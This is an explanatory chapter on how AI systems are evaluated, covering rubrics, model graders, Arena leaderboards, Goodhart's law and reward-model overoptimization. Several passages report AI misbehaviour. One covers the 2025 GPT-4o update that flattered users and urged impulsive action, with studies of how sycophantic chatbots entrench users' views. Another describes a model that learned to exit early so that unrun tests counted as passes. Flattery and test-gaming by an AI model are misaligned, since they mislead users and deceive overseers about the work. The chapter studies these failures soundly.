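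Averaging over conversations can hide danger in the same way. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average HealthBench scores within a year, but worst-case performance was a third lower and the models still handled emergencies unreliably. Those were 2025 models, but a hospital would also want the worst-case figure for newer ones.

A stricter approach is to give credit only when the work meets every criterion. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scoring this way prevents strengths from offsetting errors, but it penalizes a trivial omission as much as a serious one. An answer with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent criteria has only a 36% chance of meeting them all.

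Some qualities are also hard to write down as criteria. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics for each project but abandoned them because design work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Rubrics seem better suited to work that consists mostly of checkable facts. Brand and Burnham consider a rubric reasonable for APEX-Agents, a benchmark of banking, consulting and law tasks graded on self-contained facts.

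Scoring appearance separately from content can help when both matter. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of complex office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most attractive files of any model. But Fable 5 met 56% of the rubric, against 42% for Sol, and also did better on analytical quality. A manager who only glanced at the slides could easily have picked the weaker analysis.

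### Model graders

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use a model grader, an AI model that marks the outputs of other models. Its prompt contains the task, the output, grading instructions, and sometimes a rubric or a reference answer. Like an expert, it can give ratings, preferences or accept-or-reject verdicts.

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 checked whether an answer met each criterion. Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI compared its verdicts with physicians' and found an F1 of about 0.71, averaged over "met" and "not met". Individual physicians agreed with their colleagues about as closely. This agreement supports using GPT-4.1 to apply the criteria, but it doesn't show that answers meeting the criteria give good advice.

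For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built a GPT-5-based grader that compares two deliverables. It agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Both figures include half credit for cases where one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner. The researchers say that kappa applies less directly to such ordered verdicts, though a weighted version exists for them. If ties were rare and each side won half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and kappa would be 0.42 between experts and 0.31 between the grader and experts. The grader would then achieve about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance, so the five-point gap in raw agreement would understate its shortfall.

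Model graders' verdicts can also depend on factors unrelated to quality. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same pairs of answers in both orders, and its verdict stayed the same in only about 65% of cases. Some weaker graders rated answers higher when they were padded with repeated points. GPT-4 favoured its own answers somewhat more than human judges did, though the data were too limited to establish a bias. Those models are now out of date, but an evaluator can run the same checks on any new grader.

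GDPval's grader agreed less with experts about work from the more capable OpenAI models, which is consistent with the grader favoring its own style. But experts also disagreed more with each other about strong models, because their work is harder to tell from a professional's, and this explains part of the drop.

A grader can also fail on newer models after doing well on older ones. In 2026, the Center for AI Safety built a grader for the Remote Labor Index that opened the files in real applications. The researchers set its threshold so that its overall acceptance rate on four older agents matched the human rate. They then tried it on two newer models.

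| | Accepted by people | Accepted by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Older agents, used to set the threshold | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects that the grader accepted. Matching the overall rate on older agents did not ensure that the grader accepted the right projects. It ranked the models nearly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but exaggerated the newer models' lead. It also made Opus 4.8 look only 5% more successful than GPT-5.5, when people found it a third more successful. The researchers attribute these errors to AI agents still being bad at using professional software, which a grader must use skilfully to judge this work.

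Model graders can still give quick comparisons between new models. On GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation of GDPval, Artificial Analysis rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual rating scale, Sol's work would beat Astra's about 56% of the time. Brand and Burnham note that the earlier version of this test used a model grader and no human deliverables, so it could not measure how often any model matched a professional.

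### Correcting a model grader

The simplest correction for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as ties, so that neither answer benefits from its position. But with a grader as inconsistent as the one Zheng tested, about a third of comparisons would become ties, and the evaluator would learn little from them.

An evaluator can correct for answer length by fitting a statistical model of how the difference in length affects the grader's verdict, then estimating the win rate for answers of equal length. Yann Dubois and colleagues did this in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares chatbots' answers. Before the correction, telling one model to be brief or detailed moved its win rate between about 23% and 64%. After it, the range was about 42% to 52%. But the correction can also remove credit that a longer answer deserves, for example for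 including a warning that the shorter one left out.

Neither method corrects a grader that misjudges the work itself. As with automatic tests, that takes a hand-checked sample from each system. If experts mark a random sample of all the work, instead of separate samples of passes and failures, the evaluator can calculate

corrected rate = grader's rate on all the work + (experts' rate − grader's rate) on the sample.

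This removes the grader's bias on average, but a poor grader can make the result less precise. Suppose experts mark 60 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects. Even if the grader accepted every project that people accepted, the standard error of the corrected rate would be about 3.6 percentage points. Using the experts' 60 verdicts alone would give 2.7, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the grader. If the grader were wrong about 2% of projects, the standard error would fall to about 1.6. The evaluator can therefore use the sample to check whether the grader is worth using.

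### When experts are a poor standard

Experts sometimes disagree because one of them made a mistake, and more raters can help with that. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost on GDPval, they rated its work better than the professional's about 23% of the time. But experts may also disagree because they want different things. If half the partners in a law firm want short memos and half want long ones, the winner of a majority vote will suit only half of them. The firm would learn more from separate results for each group.

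Tiredness can make an expert's standards drift, especially when one comparison takes over an hour, as on GDPval. Evaluators can check for this by showing the expert some work twice, early and late in a session. Short reviews are less tiring but make it easier to miss something. The Remote Labor Index allows 20 minutes to judge whether a project is acceptable, although the average project took a person 29 hours. Mazeika and colleagues expect raters to agree less as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced raters and longer reviews.

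The look of a piece of work can also fool experts. In one Remote Labor Index project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a good-looking picture, but the Center for AI Safety found that it came from an image generator. The actual 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how either benchmark keeps experts from judging superficial features instead of judging the work as a paying customer would.

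When the result of the work can be observed, it is usually a better standard than an expert's opinion. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects whose results take time to appear, such as search engine optimisation, which aims to raise a website's search ranking. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs to grade work quickly, but a client who bought this service could check the ranking a few months later.

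## User ratings and preference leaderboards

An evaluator can ask the people who use AI systems which answers they like, instead of paying experts. The best-known project of this kind is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models whose names are hidden. The visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie, then learns which models wrote them. Arena (2026) claims over 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million votes.

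### From votes to ratings

A model's share of votes won would be a poor score, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model one number for its strength and assumes that only the difference between two models' numbers affects who wins. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a model with rating R₁ beats one with rating R₂ with probability

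1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

If the first model is 100 points ahead, the power is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.56, so its chance of winning is 1/1.56, or 64%.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Arena chooses the ratings that give the recorded votes the lowest average log loss. Two models' ratings can be compared even if no voter has compared the models directly. If model A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points ahead of C and should beat it 76% of the time.

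Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes. With that many votes against opponents of about equal strength, chance alone makes the model's rating uncertain by about 20 points either way, so the order of many neighbouring models on the leaderboard is unreliable.

A single strength score also hides differences between kinds of question. Suppose model A wins 70% of votes against model B on casual questions but only 40% on programming questions, and 80% of the questions are casual. Model A wins 64% of all votes and ranks 100 points above model B, yet a programmer would do better with B. Arena's separate rankings for programming, medicine, law and other fields help with this problem.

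The rating is a good measure of what many people prefer when they first read answers to their own questions, but a weaker measure of whether those answers are right. Someone who asks about a drug interaction because she doesn't know the answer can judge whether the reply is clear and polite but may not notice that it is false.

### Length, formatting and tone

Model graders tend to favour long answers, and so do people. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that started the leaderboard, tried to separate an answer's style from its content. The researchers added four style features to the Bradley-Terry model: the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold type and lists. For length, the feature is

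(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

so 20 extra words matter much more in a short answer than in a long one. The researchers then rescaled each feature and estimated its effect on the votes together with the models' ratings.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. If the features were rescaled to standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer gets an advantage equivalent to about 43 rating points, enough to win 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. Correcting for these features changed several ranks considerably.

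| Model (2024) | Original rank | Controlling for length | Controlling for formatting | Controlling for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Grok-2-mini fell the furthest, by 12 places. GPT-4o-mini's high rank had puzzled users, as had the low ranks of the Claude models.

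This correction, called style control, can remove credit that an answer deserves, as the length correction for model graders can. LMSYS acknowledges this and says randomised trials would be needed to settle how much style itself matters. The effect of style also depends on the task. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company left style control off its new search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

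Users' votes also vary with an answer's tone. In 2025 Arena had a language model label the tone of each answer and compared win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the win rate expected from a 100-point rating lead. Neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to make fun of them. Correcting for tone would remove credit earned by answers that did what these users asked.

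### The Llama 4 variant

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena in April 2025, but it was not the version Meta had released to the public. It was one of the models that dropped in the rankings when Arena adjusted for tone and emojis. *The Leaderboard Illusion* and the press soon discussed the case, and *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users had been puzzled because they did not find Maverick better than models ranked below it.

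Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons so that people could judge for themselves. It said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit", according to *The Benchmark Trap*. He was speaking of benchmarks generally, and said the team had used different models for them to get better results.

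### Testing many versions in private

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Arena in March, just before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. Companies could see each version's score and publish only the best. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies and had complained to Arena about how rarely its model appeared.

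Picking the best score exaggerates a model's strength even if all the versions are identical. Suppose a company submits 27 copies of one model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

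Arena correctly replied that the first pair had overlapping confidence intervals. Chance could easily produce a difference of 17 points. But the leaderboard gave the copies different ranks, and a company that could publish either score would choose the higher one.

The two sides also disagreed about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues reported a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena's own analysis put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and found that it disappears as new votes come in.

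Arena's figure covers only the gain that luck would produce with that many votes, not the gain from choosing a version that voters really do like better, which new votes would confirm. Arena considers this second gain legitimate because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That reply is fair if the winning version is better at what users need, but much less convincing if it won by being more cheerful and talkative, as the Llama 4 case suggests can happen. Willison adds that keeping the other scores secret deprives others of useful information about how consistently a company makes good models.

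### Who gets the data

Companies also learn from Arena what its users ask and which answers they prefer. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. Companies also get more data by testing more versions. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it ran three versions instead of one.

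Arena answered that open models make up 40.9% of the total, and that the paper's figure of about 9% leaves out models such as Llama. The 9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's 29.7% for other open models gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure. Arena also says that it shows the best models more often to give users better answers, and that these models often come from the largest companies.

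Singh and colleagues tested whether Arena data helps by training a model on mixtures with different shares of it. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model grades ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show that human voters would have liked the trained model more, though rankings on ArenaHard had previously matched those on Arena closely.

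### The rules in 2026

Arena has adopted some of the changes Singh and colleagues asked for. The current rules are in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Only the company sees the scores of unreleased versions |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, as far as Arena's system can handle them |
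| Show models at fair rates | Typically equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
| List every retired model | A public list |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |

The adjustments still allow Arena to favour leading models to some extent. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy of 30 April, gives the example of showing new and leading models more often. Even so, giving models equal chances of appearing is a change from the September policy (LMArena, 2025), under which a model's chance rose with its score.

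Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. This removes most of the boost that luck gives a score when a company picks the best of many versions. A company that lists a model before releasing it must also confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the listed one, and Arena removes the model if they differ. These rules would probably have kept the Llama 4 variant off the leaderboard, but a company can still test 27 versions and release the one voters like best.

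Arena also filters the votes. In July 2025 it removed repeated prompts, which cut about 10% of the votes. It drops conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its name. In 2026 it found that voters in one part of the site favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. It now corrects for both biases.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, began selling evaluations to companies that build models, so it now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. By 2026 it reported annualized revenue of $100 million. These payments are a reason to want the unpublished scores made public, though they aren't evidence of favouritism.

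### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score an answer for qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the ratings.

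Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual automatic tests, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions.

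The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the product. The update had just added the same kind of ratings to training, so a model that had learned to please people would also do well in the trial.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some users an optional trial before launch. OpenAI kept using the ratings, and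 it still regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong.

### Experiments with flattering chatbots

OpenAI's account covers one update and does not measure how it affected the people who used it. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how sycophantic answers affect users in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, then randomly assigned 1,604 participants to flattering or less flattering answers about personal conflicts.

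In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those whose chatbot flattered them were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet participants rated flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the flattering chatbot again. In March 2026, *Science* published an extended version of the study with 2,405 participants and similar conclusions.

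The researchers measured what people intended to do straight after reading or chatting, and some may have apologised the next day anyway. It is also hard to know who was at fault in a private quarrel that only one side has described. The other experiment partly addresses this second problem, because its participants imagined themselves in disputes from an online forum where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Flattery still made participants more confident that they were right.

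*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports a similar pattern in politics. In three experiments, 3,285 people talked to chatbots that either agreed with their political views or challenged them. People preferred the agreeable chatbots, and after a short conversation with one, they held their views more strongly and with more certainty. They also regarded the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Users' ratings of a system's bias may therefore mainly measure whether it agrees with them.

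Rathje and colleagues also found that the one-sided choice of facts made people's views more extreme, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. If that holds more widely, developers could keep the warm tone users like and still present both sides, but the added balance would hardly raise a satisfaction score.

### Liking, returning and being better off

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to put her savings into a friend's restaurant. She gives a thumbs-up to an answer that calls the plan brave, and she comes back every evening to talk about it. Whether the advice helped her may not be clear for two years. An evaluator could record her rating, her return visits or the eventual outcome, and each can mislead in a different way.

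| | What the evaluator records | What can raise it without helping | What can lower it despite helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking an answer | Votes, thumbs-up | Flattery, confident mistakes, attractive layout | Correct advice that the user didn't want |
| Returning to the product | Visits, renewed subscriptions | Habit, loneliness, a problem that remains unsolved | Solving the problem for good |
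| Being better off | Results compared with those of similar people without the system | Luck, if few people take part | Benefits that appear after the study ends |

Frequent use can accompany worse outcomes. In 2025, Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to report feeling lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. Either way, a company that measured satisfaction only by daily use would have rated these people as its most satisfied customers.

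Ratings are more informative when people give them after acting on the answer, such as when a programmer has run the code rather than only read it. Since June 2026, Arena has had an agent leaderboard that draws on what users do while working with the agents, such as downloading a file, expressing disapproval or trying again. A download is only a proxy for a useful file, but an agent needs more than a friendly tone to get one.

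These measures need as much care as votes. Arena's original steerability score counted how often an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so an agent that made no mistakes earned no credit. The score had the wrong denominator, like the hallucination rate described earlier. In September 2026 Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge.

### Where votes are hard to replace

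Users know what they want an answer for, while an outside expert often has to guess. A teacher who wants a story that will hold the attention of tired seven-year-olds can choose between two drafts better than a literary critic can. For jokes, the tone of a difficult email or the look of a picture, the output's usefulness depends largely on whether people like it. In these cases a preference vote is close to the right measure, and style control would discount some of what the user wanted.

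A stream of new questions from the public also has advantages over a fixed test. Developers can't train on the exact questions in advance, and the mixture changes as people find new uses. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students. All eight preferred leaderboards based on votes to those based on fixed tests, but they distrusted both, and seven chose models mainly on recommendations from people they knew. Seven also wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs.

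A company choosing a chatbot can avoid some of the problems of public leaderboards by running a small one of its own. Its employees can compare two systems on their normal work without seeing the names, and vote after they have used the results. Fifty votes won't separate two nearly equal systems, but they will come from the company's own users and tasks. For factual or personal advice, the company should also have someone check a sample of the winning answers, since the voters may be the people least able to spot a mistake in an answer they like.

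## What happens when a system is optimised against one score

The experimental Llama 4 model and the flattering version of GPT-4o both scored well on the metrics people were watching, but neither was a better product. Developers can raise a score in several ways, some of which improve the product more than others.

| Route | Effect on the score | Effect on the quality behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of many variants | Rises, partly through luck | Rises, but by less than the score suggests |
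| Tuning prompts and settings on the benchmark | Rises with each round | Rises while the changes help in general, then stops as they start to fit the quirks of these questions |
| Training on the metric, or on a model that imitates it | Can rise very far | Often rises at first, then may stall or fall |
| Leaked test questions in the training data | Rises | Hardly changes |
| Publishing only favourable results | The published average rises | Does not change |

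Luck matters most when the candidates are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models and found nine that it could not statistically separate from the top model on overall performance. An agency that bought the top model would be choosing partly by luck, though it would probably lose little.

It is hard to rule out that test questions have leaked into a model's training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting exact copies can leave paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions. Song and colleagues tested for leakage by having one copy of a model pass 100 benchmark questions to another copy. In one condition it passed on each question as faithfully as it could, and in the others one or more copies deleted details, reworded the question and added irrelevant material.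 The damaged versions should not have produced better answers than the faithful one, but for several models they sometimes did. Song and colleagues think the fragments helped the models retrieve questions they had seen in training. That is plausible, but several rewrites together may also restore details that the single "faithful" copy left out, and 100 questions is a small sample.

Selective reporting can change a ranking even if every published number is correct. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) added four duplicates of one benchmark to a pool covering 354 models. When the scores were simply averaged, models moved by about six places in the ranking on average. A weighting that discounts near-copies cut the movement to 0.6 places. Companies don't report exact duplicates, but five closely related coding tests could have a similar effect.

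### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four ways in which a measure stops tracking its object under pressure.

In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall people may be better at basketball on average, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant say that this is unavoidable with any inexact metric.

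The extremal form occurs when optimisation moves a system into a region where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. For example, some wind gauges read too low when the wind exceeds their design limits, so the usual link between measured wind speed and damage fails in the most dangerous storms.

Causal failures happen when someone changes the score, or something that influences it, without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. The crudest example is a teacher changing students' grades. Teaching general test-taking skills is a milder example. It raises scores on several tests and makes each a weaker sign of what the students know.

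The adversarial form requires someone else with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

These forms often occur together. A company that enters 27 variants in a leaderboard and publishes the winner benefits from chance errors that raise the winner's score, and it is also an outside party with its own reasons to want a high score.

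### The best of 100 candidates

As an example of the regressional form, suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, and each model's score is its quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring model's score is about 3.5 above average.

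Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of that is real. If a candidate scores c above average, its expected quality above average is

c × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

The variances are equal here, so the fraction is one half and the winner is only about 1.8 better than average. That is still about 71% of the 2.5 improvement that selecting with a perfect metric would have given, but it would be a mistake to report the gain as 3.5. With 10,000 candidates, the winning score would rise to about 5.4 and the winner's quality to about 2.7, so under these assumptions more selection always helps.

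That changes if the errors are occasionally enormous. Suppose the error exceeds any value z above 1 with probability 1/z. The largest of 100 such errors will probably exceed 100, while the candidates' qualities rarely differ by more than about 5. The winner is nearly always the candidate with the largest error, and its expected quality is only about 0.02 above average. A scorer with a bug that gives a huge score to an empty file would have this effect.

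El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. The example above shows the weak form, because the errors are unrelated to quality. Harm becomes possible when something that raises the score also lowers quality, as flattery can.

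### Measuring the point where more optimisation hurts

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured this effect in language models. Asking people to judge every answer would cost too much, so developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, to predict which answer people would prefer. They then optimise a language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model only approximates human judgement and makes errors of its own.

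Measuring the effect of those errors required a vast number of "true" judgements, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

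They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself to make answers with high proxy scores more likely. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. The divergence measures how different the two models' answers are. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.9 for the best of 100 and only about 3.2 for the best of 60,000.

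The gold reward rose and then fell, and a simple curve fitted each method's results. In the table, a and b are positive numbers that the researchers estimated separately for each method. The last two rows follow from the curves.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward above the starting model | d(a − b d) | d(a − b ln d) |
| Peak | d = a/(2b) | d = e^(a/b − 1) |
| All the gain gone | d = a/b | d = e^(a/b) |

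If a were 1 and b were 0.25, best-of-n would peak at d = 2, or about the best of 150 answers. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence from the starting model than best-of-n to reach the same result, so a developer cannot use d to judge which method is safer. The researchers also tried penalising this divergence. The penalty had about the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

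Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal form. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, for example, the proxy would keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the length that anybody wants. One riddle in their data asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the proxy scored "a sponge" highest. The top answer out of 100 had a much higher proxy score but was about a tornado, and the gold model scored it low. The top answer out of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored above the sponge. The gold model therefore made mistakes too, and the experiment could not detect harm that the gold scores did not reflect.

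### What later work adds

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for how the amount of preference data affects these curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the real gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward, K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning resembles the best-of-100 calculation. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above average. If the data can't identify anything better, more optimisation has nothing real to find.

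More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. Raising it by 41% means doubling the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which takes roughly a million comparisons instead of a thousand.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached. With the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3% for √M. But a curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula remains uncertain for that proxy. The pattern persisted when they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They did not use human preferences. They also did not train a language model against the proxies, so the law only describes choosing among answers.

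Developers now also train models against automatic tests and rubrics, which neither the curves nor the new law cover directly. A test applies the same standard every time, but it has gaps, and training rewards a model for exploiting them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training on programming tasks to exit before all the tests had run, which counted as a pass. Rubrics have a different kind of gap. Training on one like the invented rubric for chest pain would probably produce more answers that earn points for small merits but never mention an ambulance.

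### Why an honest forecaster can lose

Even a proper scoring rule doesn't ensure honest forecasts when only the top scorer wins a prize, because the forecast with the best expected score may not have the best chance of winning.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster in September 2024 who has to predict many political and economic events of 2025, most of which depend on who wins the presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over both results. A contestant who wants to come first should pick one candidate and answer every question as if that candidate had already won. If that candidate wins, all the answers look extremely accurate.

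Paleka and colleagues also give a toy example. A hidden fair coin determines whether a series of other coins will land heads two thirds of the time or one third of the time. Three forecasters must each give a probability of heads for every flip in advance, and the one with the best log score wins. The last two columns, which are not in their example, give the average over both cases and the chance of winning with 100 flips.

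| Probability of heads | Score per flip if heads are likelier | Score per flip if tails are likelier | Average | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 | 48% |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 | 48% |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 4% |

The honest forecaster has the best expected score but almost never wins. The winner of a 2022 contest said he had structured his answers to maximise his chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether AI forecasters do this too, since current ones are not very consistent from one question to the next. But even if none does it intentionally, when many overconfident systems enter, one of them will have guessed the shared event correctly and will top the table.

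Contestants can also improve their scores by choosing which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster with an average Brier score of p(1 − p) should expect to worsen that average by answering any question with a true chance between p and 1 − p. Someone whose average is 0.09 therefore has an incentive to skip everything between 10% and 90%, even when she knows the exact probability, although those are the questions on which people most need help. They also note that contests based on relative accuracy discourage forecasters from sharing what they know.

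Organisers can remove much of this incentive by making everyone answer the same questions and paying in proportion to the score instead of rewarding the top few. For AI systems, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, so that a lucky guess about one election helps in only one of them.

### When rankings survive

Optimising against benchmarks has also produced much real progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) notes that benchmark-driven research earned its first Nobel Prize in 2024, when John Jumper was among the winners. Researchers in his field, protein structure prediction, had long tested their methods on unpublished structures. All five models that Turtel and colleagues trained on scoring rules also improved at forecasting on questions outside the training set.

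The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has tried to explain how this can happen in spite of Goodhart's law. His answer is that rankings can stay valid even when the scores do not. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) also sets out the critics' case, including gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning".

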